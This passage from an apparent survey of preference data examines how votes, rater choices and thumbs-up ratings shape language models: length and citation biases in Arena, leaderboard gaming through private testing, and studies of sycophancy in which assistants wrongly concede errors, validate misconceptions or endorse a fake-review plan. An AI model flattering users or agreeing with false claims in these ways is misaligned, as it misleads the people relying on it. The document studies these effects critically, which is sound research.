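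A reward model can come to depend on even a preference of this size. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from the first dataset until longer answers had no advantage. A reward model trained on the rest predicted raters' choices 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 61.5% before. Having less data may explain some of the drop. On the Stack Exchange data, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so those votes contained a good deal of information besides length.

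They also trained a language model with a reward that depended only on how close its answers came to a target length, which was longer than its usual answers. Other language models, standing in for human judges, preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the training used an ordinary reward model. These experiments used small models from 2023, and the judges may themselves have favoured long answers.

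Newer data show the same preference. To measure it, Miroyan and colleagues used a method known as *style control*, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ((θ_A − θ_B) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between their responses in a feature that a program can count, such as words or citations, and each w is that feature's weight. The votes determine the strengths and the weights together.

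Suppose model N and model M meet in 2,000 votes. In half of them the responses are equally long, and N wins 55%. In the other half N's response is one unit longer, and N wins 65%. Overall N wins 60%, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by 0.41. With style control, the votes between equally long responses fix the difference in strength:

θ_N − θ_M = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20

The remaining votes fix the weight of length:

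w = ln(0.65/0.35) − 0.20 = 0.42

N keeps only about half of its lead.

In Search Arena, length had a weight of 0.334. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of length on Miroyan and colleagues' scale raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. On requests to look up a fact, the weight was 0.156, so the same extra unit raises the chance to 54%.

### Citations and formatting

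Visitors to Search Arena also tended to prefer responses that cited more sources (the number of citations had a weight of 0.209). To test whether visitors were rewarding evidence, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to break each response in about 800 conversations into claims and compare every claim with the page cited for it. Citations to irrelevant pages had almost as much weight (0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). The researchers found no significant effect for citations that contradicted the claim.

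The simplest explanation is that most visitors noticed the citations but did not open them. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Responses with many citations, relevant or not, may also have been better in other ways, for example because the model had searched more thoroughly. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical responses would show whether the citations themselves influence users' choices.

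The kind of source mattered a little. Visitors tended to favour responses that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read losing responses that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent news, so the Wikipedia result may well reflect the quality of the responses.

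The same work provides weaker evidence about formatting. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general Arena, one with web search and one without, and turned off citations so they could not affect the vote. On requests to process a text, visitors tended to prefer the version without search, which often organised its answers with headings and lists. This preference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077), and nobody varied the formatting while keeping the words the same.

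### What style control leaves in

Some features of style are linked to quality. In the antibiotics example, all 100 users preferred response B, the full explanation, to response C, the curt one. Because an explanation takes more words, style control would attribute part of B's advantage to length, and a model that habitually explains its answers could get a lower score than it deserves. Adjusting for the number of citations has the same drawback, because it discounts supporting citations along with irrelevant ones.

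Length has a lower weight on factual lookups, so part of its effect probably comes from requests that need a long answer. If people simply liked long responses, they should like them about as much when asking for a date as when asking for an analysis. Using a single length weight for all requests will adjust too much for some and too little for others.

The opposite problem occurs when none of the counted features reflect an error. Response A, which recommends amoxicillin, could have the same number of words, headings and citations as B. Every d would then be zero, and A's 60% of the votes would count entirely towards the strength of the model that wrote it. If A won because it sounded sure of itself, the regression would not adjust for that unless someone measured assertiveness and added it as a feature. Even then, the adjustment would penalise some responses whose confidence was justified.

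### Arena's leaderboard under pressure

These effects matter commercially because of Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard. The site opened in May 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. It uses Bradley–Terry scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of votes. Small differences in score can move a model several places.

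In early April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled responses they had seen on the leaderboard. The operators said that Meta's variant appeared to be optimised for human approval. They tightened their rules and released more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, in which it gave longer and more engaging answers than the public version. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so it is unclear how much of the ranking came from length and emojis. Style control could have adjusted for length, but it could have adjusted for emojis only if they were among the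 features it counted.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that Arena had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

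Private testing inflates scores because every score contains some random error. A developer that tests several versions and reports only the highest score tends to pick a version that was lucky, so on average the reported score is higher than that version deserves. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

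Real versions also differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Where the versions really differ, part of the gain is genuine because Arena's visitors do prefer the winner, although, as with any vote, their preference doesn't settle whether it is a better model.

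Access to Arena data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. A developer can therefore make a model much better at what Arena's visitors ask for and like without making it much better in general.

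They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Removing models leaves fewer indirect comparisons between models that were never paired, which makes their relative scores less reliable.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised improvements but disputed some of the critics' claims and defended the platform's "integrity and transparency". The operators said that they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best. Showing popular models more often is a reasonable way to run a website, but it still gives the largest developers the most data.

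Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and dated 30 April 2026, address part of the criticism. A score from a private test now counts as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. This should remove most of the luck, because luck in the private test doesn't carry over to the new votes. If a developer puts a model on Arena shortly before its release and then releases a different one, as happened with Maverick, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until visitors have evaluated the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Once it begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

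Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further, by publishing every private result and limiting each developer to a small number of versions, such as three at a time. Arena still lets all developers test several versions in private, subject only to its system's constraints, and withdraw them. It also shares the conversations from these tests with the developer. A company with many versions to test can still learn a great deal about what visitors like, and new votes after release will not correct for that, because they come from the same kind of visitor.

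Arena also says that it reweights the votes so that its scores stay unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for how often two models are paired, but not for a preference that most visitors share, such as one for long or confident answers.

### The case for votes

Singh and colleagues, who are among the critics of these votes, said in a presentation of their work that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right. The main reason is that the requests are real. Most tests of search models consist of short factual questions with a known answer, but only 19.3% of the requests in Search Arena were factual lookups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis and guidance, in about 70 languages. Most of these have no answer key, but the voters know what they wanted.

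Users' votes agree moderately with expert judgment where researchers have compared the two. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the Search Arena contests. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. With so few contests, the margin of error is at least nine points. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only slightly more often, so much of the disagreement may be what would arise between any two people. Miroyan and colleagues made the comparison only to check that users were not voting at random, and it does not show who was right when users and experts disagreed.

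The comparison between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro gives better evidence that votes respond to quality. Visitors did not know that one version could search the web, and they saw no citations. The 544 votes were split about evenly, with 143 for the version with search, 156 for the one without, and 245 ties. On factual lookups, where searching should help most, visitors preferred the version with search, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its answers contained more precise figures, dates and names. They did not check in this test whether those details were correct, so some visitors may have voted for the precision itself.

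## Whether choosers favour agreement over truth

Agreement with the user is harder to classify than length or the number of citations, which a program can count, because agreement makes a response better if the user is right but only more appealing if the user is wrong. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the facts or the situation call for something else. A common explanation is that people vote for responses that agree with them, and training then produces more such responses. This seems to fit cases like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but testing it requires first separating out the cases where agreement was warranted.

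### When agreement is appropriate

If researchers count all agreement as sycophancy, choosers will appear to reward sycophancy whenever they pick a correct response that agrees with the user, such as one that endorses antibiotics for strep throat. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measures *inappropriate agreement*, in which a response validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

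This definition covers more than factual errors. In one of their examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has become ill. The tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings online. The anger deserves sympathy, but the plan amounts to posting fake reviews. A response that offers sympathy but doesn't mention the extra accounts is sycophantic, even if every sentence in it is true.

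### The first detailed test

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five assistants of the time deferred to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which paid raters chose between two responses.

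They took 15,000 comparisons from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score written as a sum of features, much like style control. It predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

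No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

The regression holds truthfulness constant, so it suggests that raters rewarded agreement for its own sake. But GPT-4 was asked to judge which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user, and by that definition a recipe that leaves out dairy at the user's request counts as agreement. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show whether raters still favoured agreement when the user was mistaken.

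Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest included "climate change is a hoax" and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, they prepared a sycophantic response supporting the misconception and two kinds of truthful response. One kind only expressed disagreement, such as "That seems wrong to me", and the other explained why the belief was false.

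The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a one-sentence disagreement for 95% of the misconceptions tested. Much of this may be because the sycophantic response gave a developed argument rather than a single sentence. When the truthful response included an explanation, it usually scored higher. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic response still scored higher than the explained truthful one 45% of the time.

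Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately severe. They told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the truthful explanations. They wanted to imitate what a very capable but sycophantic model might write, so the 45% does not estimate how often ordinary sycophantic responses win.

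They also showed the sycophantic responses and the truthful explanations to paid raters, five for each misconception, and asked which was better. The raters, who were told not to look anything up, usually preferred the truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These raters did not hold the misconceptions and were judging an argument addressed to somebody else, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their choices more reliable. Users who believe a misconception may therefore choose less reliably than these raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a later experiment in which users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships.

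Sharma and colleagues found that using the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model made the responses less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training to imitate human text and example responses had probably contributed too.

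### Comfort in requests for advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice on matters with no correct answer. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy in these cases as excessive protection of the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. Their test, ELEPHANT, checks for behaviours such as comforting the user without criticism, hedging, suggesting ways to cope with the situation but not to change it, and accepting a doubtful premise.

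They applied four of these measures to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's premise or suggested only ways to cope. These choosers seem to have rewarded a gentle manner, which is often appropriate when someone is upset, more than agreement on the substance.

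The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate test, language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their responses to requests for advice, compared with 60% for people. If the paired responses in the datasets accepted it at the same 90% rate, independently of each other, only about 18% of pairs would have differed on this point, and choosers can't show a preference on it when both responses accept the framing. In addition, a small part of the data (99 requests) came from UltraFeedback, where AI models supplied the preferences.

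### Separating the two kinds of agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets with a method that accounts for whether the user is right. A language model first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also estimates how open the user is to disagreement and how much harm a mistaken response could do. It then rates the response's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The method applies fixed rules to the combined labels to determine whether the agreement was inappropriate.

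Response A, which recommends amoxicillin for a cold, would score 6 and count as inappropriate agreement. A response that endorsed antibiotics for strep throat would also score 6 but count as appropriate agreement. If an assistant strongly disputed the claim about strep throat, the grader would record inappropriate pushback.

The grader's verdict matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 responses. In the other 24, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it was stricter than the judges. They were among the study's authors and discussed conflicting cases before settling on their labels.

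The datasets differ in who made the choices. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on responses to their own requests. In HH-RLHF, paid raters acted as users and picked the more helpful response. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values, raters in five countries chose among four responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split these responses into pairs. They graded 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim.

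Their main measure is the *win–loss margin*:

margin = P(chosen response is more agreeable) − P(chosen response is less agreeable)

In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. That margin of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was also positive in every dataset when two other language models graded the responses.

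| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The HH-RLHF column fits that conclusion reasonably well, but the Chatbot Arena column does not. Its largest margin is on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement is most misleading.

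Arena's voters did not always favour agreement, though. They tended to choose the less agreeable response when they had made an invalid claim but invited criticism (a margin of −3.5). When the claim was valid and the user seemed to want only validation, the margin was +21.8. Someone who asks an open question may well welcome a correction that would annoy someone who has already made up their mind.

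### What the ties conceal

The overall margins are small partly because the two responses in a pair were often equally agreeable, as in 69.8% of pairs in Community Alignment. Ties give no evidence about whether choosers like agreement, so the shares below exclude them. The shares are calculated from the percentages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, and 50% means no preference.

| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable response | Chose the response with inappropriate agreement | Chose the response with inappropriate pushback |
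|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

When one of two responses on Chatbot Arena wrongly contradicted the user, voters rejected it about three times in four, but they rejected one that wrongly agreed less than half the time. Voters who recognised both errors and cared about them would reject both kinds of response most of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the difference in inappropriate agreement as slight, because chosen responses had it only 2.0 points more often than rejected ones in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points more often in HH-RLHF. But most pairs contributed nothing to those figures, and the votes in the pairs that did would not train a model to agree less.

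The grader was strict, which weakens this argument somewhat. It found inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of the responses that all three graders assessed, while the other two found it in 30.6% and 32.2%. Some of the responses it marked down were probably fine and deserved to be chosen, so choosers may have been closer to indifferent than the table suggests.

### Why the datasets differ

The difference between Chatbot Arena (+23.4) and Community Alignment (−2.3) could come from the choosers' tasks. A Chatbot Arena voter picks whichever response he likes better, and he may have asked about a real quarrel with his own sister. Raters for Community Alignment were working on a project about values, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues think may have led them to judge the responses more reflectively. HH-RLHF falls in between, at +3.4, and its raters were playing the part of a user. This order would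 make sense if people accept correction more readily when they have less at stake in being right.

Who the raters are may matter too. Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment recruited raters in several countries. Language does not explain the difference in the overall margins, because the Community Alignment margin was only +0.7 in English conversations. Community Alignment's American raters favoured agreement with invalid factual claims (+10.1) but disfavoured agreement with contested claims that users made about themselves (−14.2).

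However, the datasets also differ in their requests and responses. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually came from different models. If the more agreeable model also wrote better or more fully, voters may have chosen it for those reasons. The margin does not adjust for length or tone. A larger share of Arena's users also seemed closed to disagreement. Even when the comparison is limited to invalid moral claims, Arena's users may have made different kinds of claims or made them more insistently.

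Chance may also explain some of the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins for any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, a margin like Arena's would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the −2.3 may not differ from zero. To find out whether the instructions or the people caused the difference, researchers could randomly assign Arena users and recruited raters to each set of instructions and compare their choices on the same requests and responses.

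### Judges that reward support

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and these judges can introduce a preference for agreement that did not come from people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a catalogue of 3,602 values that AI systems had expressed in real conversations and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions, or *rubrics*, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony nevertheless rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

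Each value also had an opposing rubric, which rewarded qualities such as candour and correction. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with one rubric each. They used the judge's score as the reward, measured against the average for eight responses to the same prompt. After 1,000 training steps, they tested every copy on 3,328 messages that invited it to endorse a doubtful claim.

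After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to please agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and those trained with the opposing rubrics in 36.9%. This difference of 2.95 percentage points was still growing, up from 1.07 after 250 steps and 1.66 after 500. The copies trained to please agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

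A developer would be more likely to choose between a supportive rubric and a neutral one. A copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so the supportive rubrics added only about 2 percentage points. The researchers also picked values likely to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

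This experiment shows that training with a badly worded rubric can make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues never trained a model on the human choices they had analysed, so the experiment does not show that rubrics cause more sycophancy than votes do. Training the same small model on the Arena votes and testing it with the same messages would allow a direct comparison.

They found a larger effect, without any training, from placing a short profile of the user before the message. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.2% to 48%. Such large differences suggest that much depends on how a developer trains its model, regardless of which answers people vote for.

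### How far the findings conflict

The older and newer results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement helped a response win in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their largest overall margin for agreement in the same dataset, but much of that agreement was with people who were right. They also report that a later version of the ELEPHANT work found more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets, though the differences were small.

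Raters in the misconception experiment usually chose the truthful response, but those in HH-RLHF preferred the response with inappropriate agreement in 58% of the relevant pairs. The quality of the alternatives may explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues gave raters a full paragraph refuting each misconception, whereas an ordinary dataset may pair a warm, sycophantic response with a correct one that is curt or unhelpful in other ways. If so, raters would choose corrections more often if they were better written.

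A small preference can still matter in training. Excluding ties, the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is about as strong as the preference for length that Singhal and colleagues found, which was enough to make a reward model rely heavily on length. Reinforcement learning can also enlarge a small difference in scores by repeatedly favouring the higher-scoring responses.

Votes could teach sycophancy even if people wanted corrections whenever they were wrong. Suppose that 80 of every 100 claims are true and that agreeing responses win 60% of votes on those. On the 20 false claims they win only 45%, because most people prefer the correction. A reward model that can detect agreement but not truth sees only the combined rate:

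0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

The reward model will score agreeing responses higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, even when they agree with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralisation. They suggest that developers check how their data are distributed by validity, topic and openness, and give more weight to cases where users need correcting.

In this example, agreeing responses would still win 52.5% of votes if the data were reweighted to contain equal numbers of true and false claims. The preference for agreement would disappear only if false claims outnumbered true ones by two to one, and the reward model would then no longer favour agreement with users who are right, either. To reward both agreement with true claims and correction of false ones, the model has to be able to distinguish true claims from false ones.

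## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Unlike a comparison, a thumbs-up applies to a single response, and the developer does not know what the user was comparing it with. The user may mean that the response was better than expected, that it beat another assistant's answer, or only that it solved the problem. Another user who expected more may give the same response a thumbs-down.

The missing alternative also affects the mathematics. In a comparison, anything that raises both responses' scores cancels out, but with a single response nothing does. The log-odds of a thumbs-up are then:

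ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(x, y) + h(x)

Here r(x, y) is the effect of response y to request x on approval, and h(x) is everything about the request and the person making it that makes approval more likely regardless of the response. Someone who asks for a birthday poem probably has a higher h(x) than someone disputing a parking fine. A developer who ignores h(x) will mistake the effect of people's good moods for the quality of the assistant's responses.

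A rating at the end of a long conversation may reflect earlier responses or the user's own prompts, as well as the response it is attached to, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

### How few responses get a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted the ratings in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Over nine weeks, 372 users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a response to attach a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues at Meta report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

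People give ratings far more often when they have agreed to do so. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of a clinical genetics assistant in which 11 participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations.

The hearts on Meta's chatbot don't come from a random sample of users. They cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as a way of saying goodbye. If the sample were random, a low rate of rating would matter little, because even 200 ratings would be enough to estimate the share of satisfied users to within about seven percentage points.

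### When different people click

Suppose an assistant gives response A, which recommends amoxicillin for a cold, to 100,000 users, and response B, which explains why antibiotics will not help, to another 100,000. More users are satisfied with B. But users who wanted a drug and got one are delighted with A and often give it a thumbs-up, while those who know A is wrong mostly leave without rating it. Users who accept B are mildly disappointed and see little reason to rate it, while those annoyed by B tend to give it a thumbs-down because they want the company to know.

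| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Chance that a satisfied user rates | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Thumbs-up | 480 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied users | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance that a dissatisfied user rates | 0.2% | 1% |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 300 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 86% | 32% |

About 0.5% of users in this example leave a rating, close to the proportion in Cider Chat. The wrong answer gets a far better rating, although fewer people are satisfied with it.

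### Weighting each rating by its chance

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy for uneven response called *inverse propensity weighting*. It divides each rating by p, the probability that this person would have given a rating, so that each rating also stands in for similar people who stayed silent:

estimated share satisfied = (sum of 1/p over thumbs-up) / (sum of 1/p over all ratings)

For response B, the 140 thumbs-up count as 140/0.002 = 70,000 people and the 300 thumbs-down as 300/0.01 = 30,000. This gives an estimate of 70%, which is correct. The same calculation gives 60% for A, so B scores higher.

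This weighting works when p depends on something the developer records. Suppose half of 100,000 users are on phones, where 80% are satisfied and 0.2% leave a rating, and the other half are on computers, where 50% are satisfied and 1% leave a rating. Of the 600 ratings, 330 are thumbs-up, or 55%. The developer can calculate each group's p by dividing its ratings by its users, and weighting then gives the true satisfaction rate of 65%.

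In the antibiotics example, p depends on how each user felt, which nobody recorded. The developer knows only that 440 of the 100,000 people who saw B rated it. Dividing every rating by that average of 0.44% leaves the thumbs-up share at 32%. Recorded details such as the user's language or the length of the conversation help only as far as they reveal the feelings that led people to click. From the counts alone, the share of users satisfied with B could be anywhere from 0.14%, if everyone who didn't rate it disliked it, to 99.7%, if they all liked it.

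A developer could narrow that range by asking a random sample of users for a rating and persuading nearly all of them to answer. If 86.5% answered, the missing answers would leave the sample's result uncertain by at most 13.5 percentage points. But even a perfect survey would measure only satisfaction, and 60,000 people in the example are satisfied with a drug that will not help them.

Because genuine ratings are scarce, a group of people who coordinate theirs can also corrupt the signal.

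### Turning a thumb into a reward

The most direct method is to train a classifier that takes a request and a response and predicts p, the probability of a thumbs-up. The classifier is trained to minimize a loss, which is −ln p for a response that got a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) for one that got a thumbs-down. Reinforcement learning can then use the prediction as a reward.

Han and colleagues tested whether such a classifier can rank responses to the same request after training on only one response per request. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, randomly kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if raters had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. The classifier was only 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. However, every pair supplied a label, so the experiment did not reproduce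 the way real users choose which responses to rate.

A developer can also skip the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, present a method that trains the language model directly on responses marked desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method first measures how much training has changed the probability of a response:

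r = ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before this training began. The method then assigns the response a value:

- v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs-up
- v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs-down

Training raises the average value, which makes liked responses more probable and disliked ones less so. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the fixed copy. If the model raises the probability of a liked response through a change that also alters its other responses, z₀ rises too and the value hardly improves.

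The constant β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. Each rating's effect on training is proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.25 when r equals z₀, 0.20 when they differ by 10, and 0.007 when they differ by 50. A thumbs-up on a response that the model has made extremely unlikely therefore has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful protection against mislabelled examples but warn that the method may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The method offers less protection when thousands of users approve of the same agreeable mistake, because a consistent pattern is easy to learn.

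The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for having more of one kind of rating. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D ten to 15 times as large as λ_U. Even after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses from the training data, Meta's Llama-7B did better with their method than with DPO, a widely used method that needs comparisons. In another test, they kept only one response per request, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, though each figure had a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

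These experiments show that training can work without paired responses. The weights balance the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but do not correct for why people gave those ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that developers may unknowingly fit a model to an unrepresentative part of the population.

### Star ratings on eBay

An early attempt to train on real users' ratings failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the training method. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and invited shoppers to rate the translations from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

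Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66 on average. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so this comparison does not show that the shoppers were careless. Three other annotators, asked whether they agreed with particular shopper ratings, accepted 42.3%, tending to accept the high ones and reject the low ones. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that shoppers were reacting to the picture, the product or the whole transaction.

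They then trained the model using the stars as a reward and scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 28.4 before training and 28.2 after. Training on randomly shuffled ratings also gave 28.2. The training methods were designed for learning from an older system's output. They correct for which translations the shoppers saw, but not for which shoppers chose to rate.

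The logged translations helped to train the model, even though their star ratings were not useful. Training it to imitate all of them, whatever their rating, raised BLEU to 34.5. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clicks on search results worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched her search. BLEU reached 34.5, only slightly above the 34.4 they got by imitating the same titles without this reward. The share of search words that appeared in the translations rose more, from 63.2% to 68.1%, but the reward measured nearly the same thing. The click probably helped because the shopper's search also showed which words she would use for the product, which a star rating doesn't.

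### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues had far more data and a better way to test the result. They chose hearts because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. When the share of a user's messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may give hearts and keep using it.

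P[Love] is a classifier trained on a million responses. One in ten had a heart, instead of the natural one in a thousand, to give the classifier enough examples. The higher proportion raises the predicted log-odds of a heart by about 4.7 for every response, which does not change their order. Responses without a heart counted as 0, so P[Love] estimates how likely a response is to get a heart, which is different from how likely its reader is to be satisfied. In the antibiotics example, a classifier trained this way on thumbs-up ratings would score A, which got 480, above B, which got 140.

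The classifier predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from models trained on expert annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

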